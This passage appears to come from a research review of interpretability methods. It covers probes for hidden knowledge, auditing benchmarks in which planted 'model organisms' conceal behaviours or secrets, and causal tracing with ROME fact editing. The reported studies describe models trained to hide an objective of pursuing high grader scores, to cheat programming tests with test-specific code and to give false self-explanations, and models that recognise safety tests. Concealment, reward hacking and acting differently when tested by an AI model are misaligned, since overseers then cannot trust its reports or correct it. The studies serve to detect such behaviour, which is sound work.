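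They then measured how much higher the model scored "yes" than "no" in each case. This margin was always positive, which is why the model always answered "yes", but it was usually larger for valid conclusions (AUC 0.89). The margin therefore ranked the conclusions fairly well, but the cut-off for answering "yes" was too low. Changing that single number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. A tester who could see only text could do as well by putting four worked examples in the prompt. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90 per cent, about the same as the probe's.

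The probe's advantage over the margin also shrank as models grew:

| Weights | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 0.980 | 0.989 |

A small advantage remained, as the probe was still right 63 per cent of the time when the 4-billion-weight model answered wrongly. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were artificial and that they tested no model with more than 8 billion weights.

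These results weaken claims based on comparing a probe with a model's written answers. They weaken *Inside-Out* less, because it had already compared the probe with output probabilities. K depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice of cut-off does not affect it. The probe still outperformed the output probabilities on factual questions, with models of about the size at which its advantage had almost disappeared in the logic task.

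The choice of external scores leaves more room for doubt. The best of the three in *Inside-Out* came from asking the model to reply "A" if a proposed answer was correct and "B" if it was not. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can badly distort models' answers. With one arrangement of letters, their 4-billion-weight model had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Nothing that extreme happened in *Inside-Out*, but a yes-or-no question might have narrowed the gap between the internal and external scores. The definition requires the internal score to beat every external one, including those nobody has tried, so an experiment can give evidence of hidden knowledge but cannot prove it.

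Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about its knowledge that another model's activations do not. They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. Overall, the two kinds of probe did about equally well for most of the models. An obscure question is hard for any model, and the models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions.

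The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions, which appeared for all three models and all three sets of questions, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The overall pattern held when the researchers added a model with 32 billion weights. Models therefore seem to have some private information about which facts they can recall, but much of a probe's success may come from features of the question that any capable model would detect.

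### Letting the model reason first

*Inside-Out* prompted models to reply with the answer alone, but many newer models write out their reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) measured how often at least one of many attempts at a question was right, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised this rate even when the number of attempts was large, so it seems to let a model reach answers it would almost never give without it. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation of producing more tokens, and part from recalling related facts that led to the answer. When a model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

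A right answer after reasoning does not prove that the model had stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes how a model might work out where Oasis played early in its career from the facts that the band formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club, and that new bands often played there. Reasoning might also make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. If reasoning instead helps a model recall what it has stored, it should help only with stored facts. The paper concludes that recall is the main reason reasoning helps.

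Models do not necessarily reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to think step by step raised its recall by a little over one percentage point on two sets of factual questions, and that further training can also improve recall. A tester may therefore be able to elicit some hidden knowledge through text alone. Repeating the *Inside-Out* questions with reasoning allowed would show how many of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts a model can produce when it reasons first.

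### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, study unspoken information with a tool that does not learn from labelled examples. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates which words an activation would make a model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would alter the model's final vectors at that position and later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The reading for an activation vector h is then

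lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to score tokens. The result is a ranked list of words. Nobody tells the lens which statements are true, so it cannot have learned from labels how to tell right answers from wrong ones.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens displayed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. In other cases, the lens displayed words for a bug in code or for the function of a protein that the model had seen only as a sequence of letters.

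The researchers also tested whether models use these representations. When the representations were suppressed, a model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning that it did not write out. In some safety tests, the lens displayed "fake" or "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could lead to malicious behaviour that had not appeared before.

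The study also divides the information missing from a model's outputs into two kinds. A small set of representations is ready for the model to put into words, and the right question might elicit them. Most of a model's features lie outside this set, and Gurnee and colleagues describe a much larger volume of processing that models cannot report. Better questions may not reveal that processing.

The lens is limited as a way to find facts. At least in its basic form, it covers only single-token concepts, so it might miss a dose such as 1.7. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Like a log of active judgements, it cannot list the facts stored in the weights, and the study does not measure how many facts models hold but fail to state. The two lines of research could be combined in a case like the Volvo B58, where the lens might show whether Gemma's internal state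 represented "Volvo" as a possible output when it answered "BMW".

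## Whether reading a model's internals helps to find what it has learned

In the Volvo example, researchers knew the right answer and only had to check whether the model represented it. Someone who examines an unfamiliar model usually doesn't know what to look for. To test whether internal tools help in that situation, researchers train a behaviour or a secret into a model and count how often an investigator who hasn't been told what it is identifies it with each tool. A tool has to beat a baseline, usually an investigator who can only chat with the model, because ordinary questions may be enough to expose the secret. Researchers call the trained models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

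Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" of this kind with human teams in 2025. They had trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated graders used in training, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. The tools in the game included sparse autoencoders. But four teams are too few to tell how much a tool helped and how much depended on the skill of the people using it, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer.

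### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model, which can repeat the game as often as needed. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Half of the versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations. The other half learned it through synthetic document fine-tuning, from 40,000 documents that described it. Many versions then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some to imitate answers that kept it hidden, and the rest with a method called KTO, which also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

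The investigator could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queries | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, from many generated prompts | Queries | 58.0% |
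| The model's versions of what a user would write, from many generated prompts | Queries | 53.2% |
| Continuations of partly written answers, from many generated prompts | Queries | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations by another auditing program, Petri | Queries | 30.9% |
| Answers steered towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

An auxiliary model wrote the prompts for the three best tools. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it succeeded with the same tools in only 34.5 to 35.0 per cent of runs, no better than with chat. The gain therefore came from a large and varied set of prompts.

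The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The logit lens applies a model's final scoring matrix to activations from a middle layer, to show which words score highest there. On models that had learned from documents and then by imitation, the five tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and then by imitation. On the KTO models, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

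The best query tool reached 86.6 per cent on the same models where the internal tools did best. It may have had an unusual advantage, because these models were trained on documents about their own behaviour and are likely to write similar documents when they continue raw text. Developers rarely train real models on documents that describe their hidden faults.

The scoring also ignores wrong guesses. An investigator could list nine faults that the model did not have and still succeed.

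### Evidence that does not help the investigator

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator, a problem the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap".

In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without generated prompts, the investigator never tried it. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Petri's summaries helped it to recognise models that defer to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but it then recognised fewer of the models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

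The investigator also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder was more useful with a model that opposed AI regulation. Features for AI governance and criticism of governments led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the number of successful runs rose from 1 to 8 out of 16. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the query tools raised it to 15.

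The success rates therefore measure a tool together with the investigator using it. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might learn more from the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that as agents improve, they may need less help using their tools.

### Models that keep secrets

The behaviours in AuditBench are mostly habits. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied specific information that a model uses but denies having. They trained one kind of model to hint at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another kind answered personal questions as if it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing it. A third followed encoded instructions but never revealed them. These secrets demonstrably affected what the models did, whereas it was unclear whether Gemma used its information about the Volvo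 B58.

A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange. In ordinary conversations, it usually guessed better when it also saw words or features read from the secret-keeping model's middle layers. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original model, which had not been taught any secret. These readings did not help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came mainly from what the models had learned in fine-tuning.

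Internal readings worked less well when the question asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so its activations may not represent it. Queries worked better. When the guesser also saw how the model continued a partly written answer or user message, it identified the user's gender and the encoded instructions more than 90 per cent of the time. No method worked well for the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed. Cywiński and colleagues accept that a longer conversation might have exposed the secrets without special tools.

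Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, later tried their oracles on the same kinds of models. The oracle receives a question in ordinary language, such as what the secret word is, along with activation vectors from the model under investigation. Each of these vectors, v, enters the oracle at a placeholder in the text, where a program rescales it and adds it to the oracle's own vector h:

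h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words just before or after the activations it was given. None of the activations came from a fine-tuned model, so the training data contained no planted secrets. The oracle still named the secret word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier internal method. With the encoded instructions it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52. It matched or beat the best query methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

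Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle may also answer correctly only because it has reconstructed the surrounding text from the activations. For example, if an oracle reported that a model was "thinking about an overdose", it might only have worked out that the user had asked about one. Reconstruction alone cannot explain how it found a secret word that was not in the text.

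### When a model explains itself

Tools that read a model's internals should matter most when the model's own account of its behaviour is missing or false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this by controlling what models said about themselves. They fine-tuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation that cited only irrelevant facts, and a third learned no explanation.

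The investigator saw a model's decisions in ten random cases and had to predict its decisions in 90 others. The table shows the percentage it got right:

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
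| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

The gradients here score how much each fact affects the decision, and relevance patching is a more elaborate method of the same type. Relevance patching improved predictions in all three cases, by 3.7 to 6.4 percentage points, but when the model explained itself truthfully, its explanation improved them slightly more. Zhong and colleagues conclude that internal tools have an advantage over questioning a model only when its explanations are missing or false.

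They also prove a limit on what an internal reading can add. Let Y be the model's decision in a new case X, D the decisions the investigator has already seen, V the model's explanation and W the internal reading. The best achievable accuracy then rises by at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give. A fair coin toss carries about 0.69 units of information on this scale. A reading that added 0.02 units could raise accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points, and one that only repeated a true explanation could not raise it at all.

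To see why most of the tools failed, the researchers examined the scores each tool gave to individual facts in the car-buying models. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but only 2 per cent in the logit lens scores, which depended far more on which fact was being scored. A high logit lens score for "colour" might therefore mean only that the model had read the car's colour.

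The investigator in *Pando* could not choose its cases, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage. An investigator free to query the model could change only a car's colour and see whether the decision changed, directly measuring what a gradient estimates. In the models without true explanations, relevance patching led by about ten points when the investigator had seen only three decisions, and the lead narrowed as it saw more. Relevance patching may therefore help mainly by reducing the number of queries needed. Zhong and colleagues suggest a test in which investigators choose their own cases as a natural next step.

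### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

A planted behaviour is useful for testing tools only if it resembles what models learn in ordinary training. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. They ran each pair on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and, for each of the first five tokens, calculated

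δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the passages were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words read from δ included "stocks", "investing" and "high". The researchers gave an investigating agent these words and some answers steered with δ. This agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

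Even so, the method does not always lead an investigator to a particular fact. For example, one model had learned false facts about baking cakes, and the agent described the model's training as technical cooking instruction, scoring 3 out of 5. If "gentamicin" appeared in such a reading, an investigator might still have to ask the model about the dose.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to what their training examples had in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, but the models sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem with their secret-keeping models. In an earlier draft, they trained the models on the secret word without mixing in unrelated conversations, and internal methods looked unrealistically good at finding it. They then retrained the models with ten unrelated examples for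 every example that taught the secret.

Mixing in unrelated data does not reliably solve the problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train three harmless quirks into small models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. In eight comparisons, mixing made activation oracles clearly less successful twice and clearly more successful twice, and made little difference in the other four.

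The most realistic training method in the study altered part of the data for a late stage of the model's original training, instead of adding another round of training afterwards. Activation oracles identified the quirk in only 10.8 per cent of tests on these models, compared with an average of 41.1 per cent across the training methods. For models that learned a quirk from the ordinary outputs of another model that already had it, the average fell to 16.3 per cent, possibly because these models never see the unnatural text that other methods use to teach the quirk. The strongest readings also required a comparison with the original model, and an auditor of a new commercial model may have nothing suitable to compare it with.

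Damage from fine-tuning can make a model harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined models from *Pando* and *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that many had lost some of their general ability. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). When they retrained 80 of the *Pando* models more gently, the logit lens improved most on those that recovered most. Its failure in *Pando* may therefore reflect damage to the models as well as limits of the tool.

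Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical models, including a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools they tried helped an auditing agent identify this bias, but steering made the agent's answers worse when the bias was towards aggressive treatment of young patients. An agent that could only query the models did best on those that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Models with the race bias were easier to read if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but models with a gender bias were harder to read if they had kept more of their ability to converse. Because these effects differ in direction, no fixed adjustment to the AuditBench figures can predict how the tools would do on a fault that a model learned naturally.

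### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They looked for odd responses in a large set of mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, a user's program contained a line that produced a random whole number from 2 to 11. Google's model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the line's two inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model, because it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when an edit renamed them "a" and "b".

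Each edit provided a test question with a known answer, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the range that the model gives. The answer was yes if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the answer was yes. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

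None of the three tools improved predictions. This held for both main target models, when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and after an automated overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools influenced individual predictions, but misleading outputs cancelled out the helpful ones. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them. For questions whose answer was yes, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

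Planted secrets are easier to find because they are out of place. If "gold" is active in a conversation that has nothing to do with gold, an investigator has reason to be suspicious. The cause of Gemma's mistake was visible in the prompt, so the investigator would have learned nothing new from a tool that displayed "max" and "min".

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted their behaviour equally well. The original models showed no sign of using private information about their internal states.

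The study covers only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, which anyone who can query the model can find by editing the prompt. The researchers also did not let the predictor steer the model or otherwise change its activations, because this would have come close to running the experiment. The results therefore do not show that internal tools are useless. Such tools would be most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it.

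Supporters of internal tools often argue that the tools only need to suggest explanations, which researchers can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Claude Opus could guess the cause in every case from a description of the behaviour alone. However, four cases are few, and it is easier to set up a successful guess once the cause is known.

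Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internals on questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model had recognised a test, or reasoned about how it would be graded, without writing this down. Its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, include such readings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most of the examples come with caveats about how far to trust the tools. Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, so the readings cannot be used to measure how often the tools are wrong.

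## Whether locating a fact inside a model helps to change it

A physician who found a faulty rule in MYCIN could correct it immediately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to make this possible for facts in language models. They developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to rewrite the fact there. ROME often works, but later experiments cast doubt on whether tracing a fact helps in choosing where to edit it.

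### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which should continue with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher records its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. This destroys most of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
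3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the model finish.

If h is the restored vector, its indirect effect is

effect of h = P(Seattle, with noise and h restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer. A large effect means that h carried information the model needed for its answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives this example for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoration could raise it a lot.

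Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a vector at the end of the prompt in the last layers had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its next word from there. The researchers also found a second group of important vectors that they had not expected, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the one at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

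Meng and colleagues then restored the contributions of the feed-forward and attention parts separately. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject's name, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. They proposed that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

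### Rewriting one fact

ROME treats one matrix in a middle layer as a store of keys and values, much like the memory with two weights but far larger. The key, k, is the list of strengths of the layer's feed-forward neurons at the last token of the subject's name. The matrix W turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which is what the feed-forward part adds to the running vector. An edit takes three steps:

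1. Find the subject's key, k₁. The editing program runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random passages and averages the neuron strengths.
2. Find the new value, v₁. The program searches by gradient descent for a vector that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it. The search also penalises changes to the way the model continues a phrase such as "Gentamicin is a", so that the subject otherwise keeps its meaning. The weights do not change during this step.
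3. Replace W with a new matrix, W′, that turns k₁ into v₁:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ

Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

Here v₁ − Wk₁ is the gap between the new value and the layer's current one. C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text and ᵀ turns columns into rows. C measures which neurons tend to be active together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying the column Λ by a row gives a matrix of the same size as W. "Rank-one" means every row of this matrix is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

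Multiplying W′ by k₁ gives exactly v₁. Many other changes to W would also achieve this. If W was already the best fit to the sampled keys and their values, the formula gives the change that least increases the squared error on those values.

A small example shows why C matters. Suppose that the key of the fact to be edited is (1, 0) and the key of another fact is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and they overlap: (1 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.6. The simplest edit adds the gap along the first key itself, and the second answer then shifts by 60 per cent of the edit. To protect the second answer, let C be the second key's outer product with itself plus 0.01 times the identity matrix, without which C would have no inverse:

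C = (0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64) + (0.01, 0; 0, 0.01) = (0.37, 0.48; 0.48, 0.65)

C⁻¹k₁ is then proportional to (0.65, −0.48), and the second answer shifts by

((0.65 × 0.6) − (0.48 × 0.8)) / (0.65 × 1) = 0.006 / 0.65 ≈ 0.9 per cent

Suppose the first answer is a drug dose of 17, which the edit changes to 1.7, and the second is another drug's dose of 15. The plain edit would lower the second dose to 5.8, while the weighted edit would lower it to 14.9.

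This protection extends only to keys that resemble those in the sample. A third key, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to the second and plays no part in C beyond the small identity term:

| Key | Shift from the plain edit | Shift from the weighted edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8), in the sample | 60% | 0.9% |
| (0.8, −0.6), not in the sample | 80% | 124% |

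Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They counted how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, first for the original wording and then for paraphrases. They also checked whether similar subjects, such as other physicists, kept their right answers. For GPT-2 XL, the percentages were:

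| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning without a limit spread the new answer to the wrong subjects, and fine-tuning with a limit often failed on paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems. However, both fine-tuning methods trained on a single statement at a time, much less material than a developer would normally use to correct a fact. Fifteen volunteers who read text from the edited models judged ROME's output more consistent with the new facts than that of limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

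### Whether tracing shows which layer to edit

ROME's success seemed to suggest that Meng and colleagues had found where facts are stored, since its edits worked best, on average, at the token and in the range of layers that tracing had picked out. Hase and colleagues checked whether this held for individual facts. If tracing places one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 18, ROME should work better at layer 5 for the first and at layer 18 for the second.

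Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for edits, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at nine different layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the standard choice for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

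The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. These figures may exaggerate the contrast, because ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects failure at the last layer.

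The finding held when Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three editing methods other than ROME, including fine-tuning at one layer and at five. They also scored the edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance. It helped most in an artificial task that copied the tracing procedure, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

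Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the running vector, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, ROME can work at layer 6 even when the original fact is not stored there. Hase and colleagues left their explanation for others to test, but noted as a difficulty that arbitrarily swapping a model's layers does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters. Meng and colleagues, however, had cited evidence that reordering layers changes little.

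Tracing still drew researchers' attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. So a general account of how models recall facts may help with editing, even if tracing a particular fact, such as the dose of gentamicin, does not help to choose which layer to edit.

Wording also affects the result of a trace. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring these methods, the answer "Paris" traced to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt described the Eiffel Tower. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Agreement between tracing and editing success varied by model. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range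 of layers than tracing had suggested.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a general behaviour, answering questions truthfully. Their model had 7 billion weights and 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 heads and steered the model towards truthful answers by changing those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch first confirmed that this simple steering worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random ones.

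They then used training to find the best possible change at each set of heads. The selected heads now did about as well as fine-tuning attention throughout the model, but the random heads often did too. When the researchers tried 24 single heads, five were as effective as the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had scored highly with probes. Someone who had tested only one of these heads might have concluded that truthfulness was located there. A successful edit therefore shows that a place can control an answer, but it gives little evidence about whether the model normally computes the answer there.

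### Locating the mechanism of recall

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues replied that researchers had been locating the wrong parts of the model. They distinguished the parts that look a fact up from the parts that later extract it and put it into the form the prompt asks for. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so they expected it to favour the extraction parts. Editing those parts might change the answer to one kind of question but leave the fact available for other kinds.

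They tested this on facts about which sport an athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward parts of those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. For comparison, they applied the same training to parts selected by causal tracing, to random parts and to the whole model.

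The methods differed most when Guo and colleagues changed the form of the question. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers usually chose the new sport and outscored the other versions by more than 40 per cent. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at traced locations recovered up to 63 per cent of the old information, compared with about 20 per cent for those edited at the lookup layers.

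These results agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since tracing-based edits often did no better than changing the whole model. The results differ from theirs on whether locating knowledge is useful at all, partly because the two studies used different tests of a successful edit. ROME can make GPT-J give a new answer by editing almost any layer, but Guo and colleagues also required that the old answer not return when the question changed.

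The evidence for lookup layers is narrower than the main comparison suggests. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most methods did about equally well. On CounterFact, the lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice questions, but retraining did not bring back the old answers, whichever parts of the model the researchers had edited, so the retraining test did not distinguish between the methods. Choosing the lookup layers also required manual analysis, which differed between the two sets of facts.

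A direct test of location needs facts whose place in the network is already known. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created such facts in *LACUNA* by training models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's own 5 per cent of the eligible weights, scattered at random through the network. Training on ordinary text could change any weight, so the models kept their general abilities.

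Current methods for removing the details performed well when the researchers tested the models' answers. But the methods mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers restricted a simple gradient method to the right weights, it removed the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks. Locating a fact accurately can therefore help, at least with removing it. However, the researchers knew the right weights only because they had chosen them before training, and nobody knows them in an ordinary model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) also reports that removal does less damage in models whose representations overlap less.

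### Facts that follow from the edited fact

Changing one fact usually requires changing others. If the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome, for example, it would be in Italy. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. The tests in CounterFact mostly check whether a model gives the edited fact when the prompt is reworded, so a high score is weak evidence that the model gets these consequences right.

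Some consequences of a ROME edit fail to follow because the edit changes what a layer retrieves for one subject's key. A question that starts from a different subject produces a different key and may never retrieve the new value. Meng and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle, a landmark in Seattle. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's landmark, so correcting both takes two edits. The same problem occurred in the model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome but did not give it as the answer when asked about Rome's tower.

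A question about the total dose of gentamicin for a 70-kilogram patient mentions the edited subject, gentamicin, so the new value might reach the calculation. But the search for that value rewarded only the right answer to the original prompt and did not ensure that the rest of the network could multiply the new figure by a patient's weight. Other layers may also still contribute the old figure of 17, which the edit overrides for some questions but not others. Meng and colleagues did not study numerical knowledge, so their results give little indication of how well ROME would edit a dose.

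An edit can also make a model invent related details. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. These details fit the new fact, but they are false and were not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that such plausible guesses limit the usefulness of edited models as sources of information. A test of ripple effects therefore has to check for invented consequences as well as missing ones.

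### Damage from many edits

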